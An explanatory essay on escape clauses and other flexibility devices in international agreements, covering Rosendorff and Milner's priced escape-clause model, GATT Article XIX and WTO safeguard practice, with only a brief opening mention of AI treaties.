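# Escape clauses and flexible treaty design for international AI agreements

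## Why states write ways out into their agreements

An escape clause lets a state suspend an obligation under an international agreement for a time without violating the agreement or ending it. This definition comes from Rosendorff and Milner (2001), whose paper *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* set out to explain why almost every trade agreement contains such a clause. Withdrawal rights, expiry dates, renegotiation and procedures for updating rules are also built-in ways for an agreement to adjust to changed circumstances, which the literature calls flexibility. Political scientists developed the theory by studying trade, commodity and arms treaties. It matters now for proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) because their drafters must write rules for a technology that changes much faster than treaties do.

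Governments sign agreements without knowing how burdensome they will be to keep in five or ten years. A government that may drop an obligation whenever compliance becomes awkward has promised very little, and its partners have little reason to spend money on keeping their own side of the bargain. But if an agreement has no way out, cautious governments refuse to sign, and those that do sign break the rules outright when a crisis makes compliance too burdensome. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements* (2012), describes the negotiators' task as choosing devices loose enough to win agreement and tight enough to deter opportunists, and compares these devices to insurance policies. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), points out that uncertainty can keep wary states from agreeing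 at all and is a major reason why states that did agree break their commitments.

### Article XIX of the GATT

The standard example of an escape clause is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty in which governments committed to lower their tariffs. If "unforeseen developments" and a country's obligations under the treaty lead to a surge in imports of a product that causes or threatens "serious injury" to domestic producers, the government may suspend its obligation for that product, but only as far and as long as the injury requires. It must first give written notice and consult the exporting countries, though in an emergency it may act at once and consult immediately afterwards. If the talks fail, it may still go ahead, but the exporters may then suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own. For example, a country that raises its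 tariff on shoes may face a higher tariff on its wheat exports.

An early dispute showed how strictly members would read these conditions. The United States lowered its tariff on women's fur felt hats in 1947 and later withdrew the concession, and Czechoslovakia complained. According to the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a working party held in 1951 that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development, but accepted that American officials could not have foreseen how far the change would shift the market towards imports. It found the evidence of injury inconclusive, gave the United States the benefit of the doubt and concluded that Czechoslovakia had not proved its case. That reading left governments considerable room to judge their own emergencies. Much of the deterrent against abuse therefore came from the trade concessions that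 exporting countries could withdraw in response.

Escape clauses also exist outside trade. Helfer notes that several human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights during a national emergency, subject to notification and review.

### The other devices

An escape clause temporarily releases one state from some or all of its obligations without changing the rules. The other devices end a state's membership, end the agreement, or change the rules for every state that accepts the change. The table shows the usual form of each device, though particular treaties vary.

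| Device | What changes | Who decides | Does the state stay bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escape clause | One state's duty under a rule, for a time | That state, if it meets the conditions; some clauses also require approval | Yes, and the suspended duty returns |
| Withdrawal clause | One state's membership | That state, usually after a notice period | Only until the notice period ends |
| Fixed duration | The whole agreement lapses on a set date | All the parties, when they sign | Until that date, unless it renews |
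| Scheduled renegotiation | The terms, for all parties | The parties together, at a time set in advance | Usually to the old terms until new ones replace them |
| Amendment | The treaty's text | The parties together, then usually each state by ratifying | Yes; a state that does not ratify usually keeps its old duties |
| Technical annex | Lists, limits or methods attached to the treaty | Often a meeting of the parties, without fresh ratification | Yes, often to the new details as well, unless it may opt out |
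| Framework convention with protocols | Detailed duties, added in later treaties | Each state, protocol by protocol | To the convention, and to the protocols it joins |

Withdrawal clauses most often require six or twelve months' notice, and most let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties are the main exception, but even there the departing state generally judges for itself whether its reason is good enough. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. States do not withdraw often. Among 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, Helfer found that 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost at least one member through withdrawal. A right to leave therefore does not by itself lead to mass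 withdrawal, though the count includes treaties that require so little that states have little reason to leave.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed duration, which can look like weak commitment, often makes commitment possible, citing the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. The agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could not have settled on a permanent division, but because the quotas would expire, each side could accept them for a few years. The exporters and importers changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last, and cooperation continued throughout.

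A treaty can provide for renegotiation without setting an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for its first thirty years the parties could change it only by unanimous consent. After that, when they had seen how the treaty worked, any one of them could press for a renegotiation under majority rule.

The treaties on the ozone layer combine the last three devices in the table. A 1985 framework convention set out general duties, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added limits on named chemicals. The protocol's parties can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on its lists, and the result binds all of them, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

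Outside trade, escape clauses are less common than withdrawal clauses. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty series and found an escape clause in 19 percent and a withdrawal clause in 70 percent. Only 13 agreements had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or time limit. More than half ran for a fixed term, which is evidence against Rosendorff and Milner's remark that expiry dates and planned renegotiation are more burdensome for states than escape clauses and therefore used less. However, the sample is not a fair test of trade. It covers agreements on commodities, finance, investment, money, the environment, human rights and security, but has no category for general trade agreements, where escape clauses are most common.

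### The Rational Design project

Rosendorff and Milner wrote their article for the Rational Design project, a research programme that explains the features of international institutions as deliberate choices by self-interested states. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by the project's organisers Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, argues that governments would have little reason to fight so long over voting rules and exit terms if these did not affect what they got. The organisers were arguing against realists, who regard institutions as little more than a reflection of which states are powerful, and constructivists, who stress the norms that institutions spread.

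The project compares institutions on five features:

- membership, or who may join;
- scope, the range of issues an institution covers;
- centralization, meaning how far a single body collects information, runs negotiations or enforces rules;
- control, which in practice mostly means voting rules and vetoes;
- flexibility, how rules and procedures accommodate new circumstances.

Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility, adaptive and transformative. An escape clause is adaptive because it isolates one special problem, such as a jump in steel imports from a few countries, and leaves the institution unchanged. Expiry dates and renegotiation are transformative because the parties may end up with a different agreement.

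The organisers then reasoned informally from the general theory of rational choice to propose sixteen conjectures linking these features to the problems that states face. Two concern the demand for flexibility. Conjecture F1 holds that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning uncertainty about an agreement's consequences. A state that fears an unpleasant surprise will accept a commitment it can adjust when it would refuse a rigid one. Flexibility does not help a state that is unsure whether its partners are secretly cheating. For that, states need information about each other's behaviour.

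Conjecture F2 is that agreements are more flexible when the distribution problem, the dispute over who gets how much, is more severe. Canada and the United States may know exactly how many salmon their boats will catch and still disagree about each country's share. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that such disputes are worse when states expect a bargain to last for decades, because each will hold out longer for a good one. If the parties can adjust the terms later, the initial terms matter less.

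Flexibility also creates problems. States stretch the meaning of escape clauses in their own favour, and renegotiation gives each of them a chance to withhold agreement until the others make concessions. Both problems grow with the number of members, so a further conjecture, F3, is that larger institutions will be less flexible.

In the closing article of the *Rational Design* project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reported support for F1 in all five studies that examined it, and for F2 in three of four. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the organisers had asked contributors to take up only the conjectures most relevant to their research, and one of the supporting studies, by Rosendorff and Milner, is a formal model with illustrations, not a statistical test.

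### Cooperation without an enforcer

Their model starts from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each would gain most by raising its own tariffs while the other kept the agreement, and would lose most if it alone kept the agreement. If both raise tariffs, both end up worse off than if neither had. When the countries meet only once, each does better by raising its tariffs whatever the other does, so both raise them, and there is no world government to stop them.

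The agreement can hold if the countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 a year when both keep tariffs low, 1 when both keep them high, and 4 when it cheats on a faithful partner. Cheating gains a country 1 this year. If the partner responds by ending cooperation for good, the cheat receives 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a yearly loss of 2. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next year relative to this one. With δ at 0.6, next year's loss of 2 counts as 1.2 today, the following year's counts as 0.72, and all the future losses add up to 3. This is more than the 1 gained by cheating, so the country keeps its word. In this example, any δ above one third is enough.

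Cooperation can break down after a shock, an unforeseen change that raises what a government would gain by breaking the rules in a given period. Suppose cheap imports flood in just before an election, and the gain from cheating jumps from 1 to 6 for that year only. The gain exceeds the 3 that future cooperation is worth, so the government raises its tariffs. Its partner carries out the threat, and the agreement ends, even though both countries would have wanted it back the next year. To keep complying through a shock of this size, a government would need a δ above three quarters. Koremenos and colleagues also use the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation to measure how hard an agreement is to enforce.

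One remedy is to punish violations for a few years instead of forever. George Downs and David Rocke studied agreements of this kind and found that domestic political uncertainty leads states to choose shorter punishments. This reduces cooperation, because the threat of a short punishment can support only modest commitments. Rosendorff and Milner drew on this finding and looked for an arrangement in which a government under sudden pressure could break a rule openly, accept a penalty, and return to compliance without facing retaliation.

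The case for an escape clause rests on three claims. The first is that when domestic politics are uncertain, both countries can expect to do at least as well with a suitable clause as without one. The second is that the clause works only if a government must give something up to use it, since governments would otherwise invoke it all the time. The third is that the clause makes agreements easier to reach, because a government that can get temporary relief later has less to fear from the terms it accepts today.

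## How a priced escape clause keeps an agreement alive

Rosendorff and Milner model a trade agreement as a two-stage game. Two governments first bargain over a penalty, k, that each will pay whenever it uses the escape clause. They then choose their tariffs in each period.

### The government's choice

Each country has one firm, and both firms sell the same good in both countries. A home tariff raises the home firm's profits and a foreign tariff lowers them. In each period the home government tries to maximise

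W = CS(t) + γΠ(t, t*) + tM(t)

Here t is the government's own tariff and t* is the other country's. CS is what consumers gain from low prices, Π is the firm's profits and tM is tariff revenue. The weight γ measures how much the government values profits, because it wants the firm's contributions and political support. γ varies randomly from period to period, and an unusually high value is the shock that puts the agreement at risk. It could rise because a fall in import prices leads firms to lobby harder, because the public comes to favour protection more, or because new campaign finance rules give firms more influence. Each government knows its own current γ but not the other's, and neither can foresee later values.

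The possible payoffs in a period are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

- D, when a government breaks the rules and its partner complies;
- P, when both comply;
- N, when both break the rules;
- S, when a government complies and its partner does not.

D is always the largest, followed by P, N and S, but the gaps vary with political pressure. The gain from breaking the rules, B = D − P, grows as γ rises.

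Suppose first that the agreement has no escape clause and that any breach ends cooperation for good. The threat has to deter a government even in its worst period, when B is at its maximum. Losing P − N in every later period is worth δ(P − N)/(1 − δ) today, with P and N now standing for averages over all possible shocks. Lemma 1 in the paper follows directly. Cooperation survives every shock only if

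δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

A very rare emergency can therefore decide whether the whole agreement is sustainable.

The escape clause also lets each government break the rule openly and accept the penalty k, which leaves it with D − k if its partner complies. The partner receives S for that period and does not retaliate, and both return to the agreed tariffs in the next period. A government's choice depends on the critical penalty, K, the most it would give up to stay in the agreement. It stays in if either B or k is no higher than K, complying when B is below k and using the escape clause otherwise. If both exceed K, it breaks the agreement outright and cooperation ends.

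In the first stage the governments choose k with all this in mind. If p is the probability that a government complies in a given period, Rosendorff and Milner put its average payoff per period at

p²P + p(1 − p)(S + D) + (1 − p)²N − (1 − p)k

A higher k makes compliance more likely but each escape more expensive. Because the two governments are identical, they both want the k that makes this sum largest. If that k is above K, they settle for K (Proposition 2).

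In three corollaries, the paper concludes that a suitable clause leaves neither government worse off and makes agreements easier to reach, and that governments use the clause less as its penalty rises. Setting the penalty also involves a trade-off between rigidity and stability. A low penalty produces a stable agreement that governments often suspend. A higher penalty makes them comply more, but once it exceeds K, no government will use the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement, as it would without a clause.

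### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by allowing only two sizes of shock. A state receives 6 in each period in which its partner complies and 0 otherwise. If it breaks the rules itself, it gains an extra 1 in an ordinary period and an extra 5 in a bad one. Nine periods in ten are ordinary. If both states comply, each gets 6, so P = 6. If both break the rules, each gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 on average, so N = 1.4.

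Without an escape clause, cooperation needs a δ above 5/(6 − 1.4 + 5), or 0.52. If δ is 0.5, losing 4.6 in every later period is equivalent to losing 4.6 today, which is less than the 5 a state gains by cheating in a bad period. The agreement therefore holds in ordinary periods and collapses the first time either state has a bad one. The chance that at least one state has a bad period is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, each time, so the agreement lasts 5.3 periods on average, counting the one in which it fails.

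Now add a clause with a penalty of 2. In an ordinary period a state complies, because escaping would mean paying 2 to gain 1. In a bad period it escapes, pays the penalty and keeps 3 of the 5 it gains. Its partner complies nine times in ten, which is worth 5.4 a period, and its own escapes add 0.3. The agreement therefore gives it 5.7 a period, 4.3 more than it would get if cooperation ended. At a δ of 0.5, that advantage over all future periods is also worth 4.3 today. A state that refused to pay the penalty would save 2 but lose 4.3.

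The same calculation for other penalties gives K = 4.5δ/(1 − 0.9δ), which is 4.09 when δ is 0.5. The table shows the results for this discount factor. The last column is the sum of a state's expected payoffs over all periods, with later payoffs discounted.

| Penalty k | Ordinary period | Bad period | Fate of the agreement | Total value to each state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Escape is always tempting | Escape is always tempting | No real cooperation | No more than 2.8 |
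| Above 1 and up to 4.09 | Both comply | The affected state escapes and pays | Lasts | 11.6 at the bottom of the range, 10.98 at the top |
| Above 4.09 | Both comply | The affected state breaks the agreement | Ends after 5.3 periods on average | 10.36 |

The best penalty k here is just above 1. A higher one deters no more breaches and only adds to governments' losses in bad periods. The choice would be harder if shocks came in many sizes, because each increase in k would also discourage governments from using the escape clause in some moderate emergencies.

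The comparison with permanent punishment somewhat overstates the clause's advantage, because states could also agree to punish a breach briefly. If they answered each breach in this example with a single period of high tariffs on both sides, the agreement would be worth 11.02 to each state. That is less than it would be worth with a low-priced clause, but slightly more than with a clause at the highest workable price.

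In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) calculate how little cooperation short punishments can support. Their example assumes that tariffs would be 100 percent without a treaty. With δ at 0.95, punishing for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Downs and colleagues explain that governments still avoid severe penalties because leaders know they may someday face irresistible pressure to cheat. They want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat in an emergency. Rosendorff and Milner build the same compromise into k.

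### Why a state pays without a court

The penalty is self-enforcing as long as k is no higher than K. A government pays it because its partner would otherwise treat the escape as an ordinary breach and stop cooperating, so nobody has to seize the government's assets or order it to comply.

The partner does need to know whether a government that used the clause has borne the penalty. In the model, the international institution checks this and tells the other governments. Rosendorff and Milner regard supplying this information as the institution's crucial role, and compare it to the medieval Law Merchant, a system of private judges who helped traders find out who had dealt honestly. States may accept an institution with this modest role more readily than one with powers of its own.

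An escape clause can burden the government that uses it in ways other than the retaliation that Article XIX allows. The government might lower another tariff to make up for the one it raised, or have to draw up a plan to restructure the protected industry, which is expensive and can be unpopular. Having to prove serious injury also discourages use. A lower tariff elsewhere helps the exporters hurt by the raised tariff, while a difficult application procedure only burdens the applicant. The formal model resembles the second case, because the penalty reduces the escaping state's payoff without increasing its partner's. In a later thesis, *Essays on Uncertainty and Escape in Trade Agreements*, the escaping state compensates its partner instead.

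A government in the model never has to prove that it faces an emergency. If the penalty for using the clause is set correctly, only governments under heavy pressure will accept it. Real clauses such as Article XIX add a test of injury. This test matters if firms can create the pressure themselves, for example if an industry lobbies harder because it knows relief is available. In the model, pressure comes from shocks that do not depend on whether a clause exists.

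### Can a clause rescue any agreement?

Cooperation without an escape clause requires a sufficiently high discount factor. Rosendorff and Milner argue that, with their clause, some penalty k will sustain cooperation at any discount factor, because negotiators can lower k for governments that care less about the future.

The worked example contradicts this. K falls as δ falls, and reaches 1 at a δ of about 0.19. Below that point, a penalty low enough for a state to accept in a bad period is also too low to stop it escaping in ordinary ones. Both states would then suspend the rules all the time, which is no better than having no agreement. The clause therefore cannot make cooperation possible between governments that hardly value the future, but it still helps a great deal, because it lowers the discount factor that a lasting agreement needs from 0.52 to 0.19.

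The claim rests on a mistake in the paper's appendix. To find K, the proof compares what a government gains by defecting now with what it loses from the next period onward. It correctly discounts the payoffs after a breakdown to δN/(1 − δ), but it enters the value of continued cooperation as V. That cooperation also begins in the next period, so its value should be δV.

This slip matters because the proof depends on the case where the penalty is zero. With k = 0, both governments always escape, so continuing the agreement is worth as much as ending it and the difference should be zero. In the appendix, however, the difference is N, a positive number, for every value of δ, and the proof that a positive K always exists relies on this result. Under the uncorrected condition, a government in the example that places no value on the future would accept a penalty of 4 to preserve the agreement.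 With the correction, a workable penalty exists only for some combinations of shocks and discount factors.

A second, less damaging problem is that the appendix values escapes at the average payoff over all shocks, even though governments escape only when their gain is unusually large. In the example, the proof therefore undervalues the clause, giving 5.54 per period before penalties instead of the correct 5.9.

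At the other end of the range, patient governments do better with a strict rule. Once δ is above 0.52 in the example, the threat of permanent breakdown is enough to make both states comply even in bad periods, and each receives 6 every time. A clause that they use gives them at most 5.8, because each escape brings the user 5 and takes 6 from its partner, and the penalty is a further loss. The claim that a suitable clause leaves neither government worse off holds here only because the paper counts clauses with penalties so high that nobody ever uses them. The practical case for flexibility is therefore strongest when governments value the future enough to accept a meaningful penalty but not enough to comply with a strict rule in every bad period.

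### Fearon's worry about long agreements

The model so far covers how states keep an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled the hard bargaining that comes first when states expect an agreement to last. Two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they settle, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen terms.

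Let one deal give the first state a share x of the benefits and the other a smaller share y, with the rest going to the second state. While they hold out, the states bear costs of c₁ and c₂ a year. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, so that a low r means they are patient. Take shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and waiting costs of 0.5 for each side. With r at 10 percent the expected delay is two and a half years. With r at 2 percent it is twelve and a half. Patient states have more to gain from better terms and lose less by waiting for them. Fearon also found that states settle sooner when they expect the benefits of cooperation to run out after a limited time.

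Rosendorff and Milner offer two replies. An escape clause makes the original division less final, since a government that later finds it unbearable can suspend its obligations, pay for doing so, and return to the agreement. Also, nobody can predict the shocks, so a negotiating government does not know how much it will gain or lose from particular terms. They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their place in society.

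Both replies are plausible, but the formal model does not test them. Its two governments are identical and bargain only over k, so they have nothing to disagree about. The paper claims to prove that a clause makes agreements easier to reach, but its proof shows only, subject to the mistake above, that a clause sustains cooperation at a wider range of discount factors. That result is about enforcing agreements, while Fearon was concerned with how long states take to settle on one. A clause could even worsen the delay, since states have more reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will survive future crises.

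Governments in different circumstances can disagree about how large the penalty should be. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that a country that absorbs shocks easily, or whose leaders are hard for special interests to capture, would want a high penalty, while a more vulnerable country would want a low one. They left the question of how countries would bargain over the penalty for later research.

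### The comparison with breach of contract

Rosendorff and Milner liken their argument to the theory of efficient breach in contract law. Suppose a seller has promised a machine to one buyer, and another buyer then offers $50 more. If the first buyer would lose $20 by going without the machine, the seller can break the contract, pay $20 in damages and still gain $30. Under the theory, the law should allow this, because enforcing the original sale would waste that $30. People may also sign contracts more readily if they know they can pay to get out of them.

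Schwartz and Sykes take a similar approach to the WTO's remedies in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*. Frischmann (2003), in *A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law*, objects that the comparison with private contracts leaves out the hard part of international law, which is getting states to comply at all. A seller pays damages because a court can force it to. The escape-clause model addresses this objection, since a government accepts the penalty only while it is smaller than the value of future cooperation to that government.

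The analogy also fails because, unlike the seller's breach, an escape in this model never creates a surplus. Rosendorff and Milner define the cooperative tariffs as those that maximize the two governments' combined payoff under the current period's political pressures, so a government that departs from them can gain no more than its partner loses. States in the model tolerate escapes because the agreement would otherwise end, so they do better without escapes when a strict rule can hold.

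Maggi and Staiger (2011) use a model closer to the legal theory. They compare a strict rule, which a government can change only with its partner's consent, with one that lets it break the commitment and pay damages. They assume that governments can renegotiate but that compensation between them is inefficient. The strict rule is best when uncertainty about the joint benefits of free trade is low, and the right to breach and pay damages is best when it is high. This result supports the general link between uncertainty and flexibility without relying on the threat of collapse.

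### What the model assumes

The argument simplifies by assuming only two states and treating them as identical. In an agreement with many members, one use of the clause may harm several partners by different amounts, and they may disagree about how much payment is enough. The argument also depends on payment being visible. If a government can pretend to pay, or if its partners cannot tell a real sacrifice from a policy it had already planned, it gives up no more by using the clause than it would by breaching the agreement undetected.

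Political pressure is harder to observe than payment. The cooperative tariffs depend on the current pressures in both countries, but the paper assumes that each government knows only its own. It does not explain how the governments find the right tariffs. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) later made such private information central to their analysis in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*.

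Rosendorff and Milner also assume that shocks strike the two countries independently, though they say that linked shocks would not change their main result. The worked example supports this. If both states always had their bad periods at the same time, the same penalties would work, and an agreement without a clause would still last only ten periods on average rather than indefinitely.

Persistent shocks are a more serious difficulty. The model draws a new level of pressure each period, independent of the last, so a government that escapes can return to full cooperation as soon as the period ends. But the paper's own examples of shocks include new production technology and changes in political institutions, which can last for decades. A government facing a permanent change would want to use the clause repeatedly. Its partner would keep receiving S and, unless the penalty made up for this,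 would soon have little reason to keep complying.

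## What trade and arms treaties show

If having to pay compensation discourages governments from using an escape clause, they should use it less often than alternatives that require no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner looked for this pattern in trade, where a government under pressure can choose among several legal ways to protect an industry. Governments owed exporters compensation for invoking Article XIX but not for imposing antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices and that injure domestic producers. Governments invoked Article XIX 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but took more than 2,000 antidumping actions from 1970 to the mid-1990s.

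These counts exaggerate how much governments are deterred by what they must give up to use the escape clause. Governments count an antidumping measure separately for each exporting country, while a safeguard, the usual name for protection under the escape clause, normally covers imports from all countries. Antidumping duties are also politically attractive because they let a government accuse foreign firms of unfair trade instead of admitting that its own industry has become less competitive (Bown 2002, *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*). Still, governments imposed over 700 antidumping measures from 1987 to 1994 and only 18 under Article XIX, a gap too wide for double counting to explain.

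Rosendorff and Milner have less evidence that an agreement collapses when its escape clause is too hard to use. They cite the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members promised to keep their currencies within set bands. As monetary union approached, the members made it harder to change the bands, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. But high German interest rates and currency speculation were also pushing both countries out.

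### After the price fell

The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO in 1995, is a better test because it changed the penalty for using the escape clause. Its Agreement on Safeguards removed exporters' right to retaliate during a safeguard's first three years, provided that imports had risen in absolute terms. It also banned "voluntary" export restraints, an easier alternative to safeguards in which exporters agreed to sell less and kept the higher price that resulted. Both changes should have led governments to use the escape clause more.

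At first, governments rarely used safeguard measures. Bown counted 20 from 1995 to 2000, compared with 333 antidumping measures from 1995 to 1997 alone. He argues that antidumping was still the less burdensome choice, even for a government that expected a legal challenge. For example, when Switzerland complained about Australia's antidumping duties on coated paper, Australia settled by ending the duties and refunding the money.

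Use of safeguards did rise over a longer period. The WTO's *Sectoral Distribution of Measures by Reporting Member* lists 213 safeguards from 1995 to 2023, or 7.3 a year, compared with 3.3 a year under the old rules. But the organisation also had more members, and the increase came from new users. Australia, the European Community, the United States and Canada accounted for 111 of the 150 earlier safeguards but only 13 of the 213 later ones. Indonesia, India and Türkiye together imposed 72. Antidumping measures remained far more common, with 4,521 by mid-2023 according to the WTO.

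The prediction therefore holds for the total but not for the governments that had used the clause most. One likely reason is that WTO judges read the conditions for safeguards strictly, which made safeguards harder to justify legally even as the compensation owed for using them fell. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* makes the related argument that weaker flexibility mechanisms have made cooperation among the major trading countries harder to sustain.

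Shocks also affect how often governments turn to safeguards. The WTO's *Safeguard Initiations by Sector* records 34 new investigations in 2002, a year of turmoil in the steel trade, and only 4 in 2022. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 21 in roughly the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record, and suggests that Chinese exports are part of the cause. The agreement's text did not change between these years, so the swings fit the model's other prediction, that governments escape when the pressure on them outweighs what they would lose by escaping.

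### Do states with an escape commit to more?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether the option to escape makes states more willing to cooperate, which cannot be determined by counting escapes. They compared states that had a domestic antidumping mechanism with states that did not. WTO rules permit antidumping duties, but a government needs its own law and investigators to impose them, so only some members could use this flexibility.

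A government may set up an antidumping system because it already plans to open its markets, so simply comparing states with and without one would be misleading. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining the WTO makes states more likely to adopt such a system, and they therefore modelled the decision to adopt it as well as its effects. After this correction, states with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

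This is the best statistical support for the claim that flexibility deepens cooperation. But any such correction depends on assumptions about why states adopt antidumping laws. The result also concerns the form of escape that is easier to use, so it does not show that states would commit as deeply if their only way out were as hard to use as Article XIX.

### What restrains abuse

Krzysztof Pelc (2009) found that compensation was common only in the 1950s, and challenged the idea that it deterred abuse of Article XIX. As Helfer recounts, its role became trivial even as the number of safeguards grew. Governments came to rely instead on what Pelc calls appeals to exception. A state that wants relief must show that its circumstances meet set criteria, and other states can challenge its case before the WTO. For example, after the United States imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in 2002, other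 members challenged them and won, and the United States lifted them the next year.

Pelc follows one clause over time, which avoids comparing treaties that states designed for different purposes. But governments chose when to invoke the clause. Those that expected exporters to demand heavy compensation may have turned to antidumping or export restraints instead, so the prospect of having to compensate exporters could have deterred them from invoking the clause without this showing in the record.

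Pelc's finding is consistent with the claim that escape must impose some burden on the state that uses it, because Rosendorff and Milner count proving an emergency as part of that burden. But it undermines their account of the institution, which in their model only has to report whether a state has borne the burden. Under Pelc's account, someone must also judge whether the emergency is real. The WTO has become worse at this since December 2019, when US vetoes of new appointments left its Appellate Body unable to hear cases. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that does not function, unless it has joined the group of members that accept arbitration instead.

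*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005, the published version of their 2004 paper) shows why an escape clause needs some limit on its use when only the government itself knows how much pressure it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty caps a tariff at 10 percent in normal times and 25 percent in emergencies. A government that wants 15 percent will claim an emergency and charge 15, and nobody can prove the claim false. One that wants 8 percent will charge 8 under either cap. The 10 percent cap therefore never constrains anyone, and the treaty works as if it had a single cap of 25 percent.

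Bagwell and Staiger examine three ways to make a false claim unattractive:

- The government must charge exactly 25 percent if it uses the clause. One that wants 15 may then prefer to stay at 10.
- It must pay its partner. If governments value the future enough, a payment that rises with the tariff can produce the tariffs that are best for the two governments together.
- It must wait before using the clause again, so that a false claim today leaves it without relief in a later emergency.

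WTO rules already contain a version of the third. A government that protects an industry must generally then leave it unprotected for just as long. This partly replaces the compensation that the Uruguay Round removed, although Bagwell and Staiger think the removal is a reason for caution.

*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond 2017) models agreements in which other states can verify a claimed emergency, but only through a costly investigation. The best agreement lets a government set any tariff below a cap and requires an investigation before it may go higher. A high cap means fewer investigations but leaves exporters exposed to tariff increases. The cap should therefore be low, and escapes more frequent, where the importing country buys so much of a product that its tariff pushes down the world price, because that is where tariffs harm foreign sellers most.

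WTO data fit this prediction. Beshkar and Bond find that countries have lower tariff caps, and use safeguards more often, for products in which they have more market power. In 2007 applied tariffs were below the cap in 54 percent of product categories across 106 members, though these categories covered only 22 percent of imports. A government could raise these tariffs up to the cap without invoking any clause, so counts of safeguards leave out much of governments' flexibility. Beshkar and Bond's evidence bears on why governments choose different treaty terms, while Kucik and Reinhardt try to measure the effects of flexibility.

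### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, including in a war or "other emergency in international relations". The government owes no compensation, need not prove injury and faces no time limit. The model predicts that governments will overuse an escape clause this easy to use, yet for decades they rarely invoked it. They may have feared that others would copy them, which would have given them a reason for restraint that is not in the article's text.

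That restraint has weakened. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may decide whether an emergency exists, though the state has wide discretion over how to respond. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that security justified the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, which left the ruling without legal force. According to World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO*, the United States was still defending its steel measures under Article XXI in 2026, while Brazil and China expressed concern about the effects on the trading system. Whether a tariff is classed as a safeguard or a security measure matters because exporters can claim compensation only for a safeguard.

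The WTO reported in December 2025 that new import measures, not counting trade remedies such as antidumping duties, covered $2.64 trillion of trade, or 11.1 percent of world imports, more than four times the previous figure. Most of the increase came from developments since early 2025, including measures that governments justified by national and economic security. Not all of these measures relied on Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, but the increase shows how little protection a clause offers when the government using it largely decides for itself whether it applies.

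### Suspension and withdrawal in arms control

Rosendorff and Milner expect escape clauses to be rarer where leaders face fewer domestic shocks. Helfer describes two relevant studies of human rights treaties. The first, using data from 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies, where courts and voters can hold leaders to account, are the states most likely to formally suspend rights during an emergency. The second found that autocracies commit more violations during declared emergencies, but found no such increase in democracies. These results support the link between domestic pressure and demand for escape clauses, but they also show that the clauses do least to restrain the governments most likely to abuse them.

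Rosendorff and Milner point out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements have no clause for temporary suspension, though some allow withdrawal and some expire on a fixed date. They infer that domestic shocks matter less in arms control, because interest groups are less organised and the armed forces help to negotiate the treaties. But they do not measure those shocks separately, so the missing clauses cannot also count as evidence for the theory.

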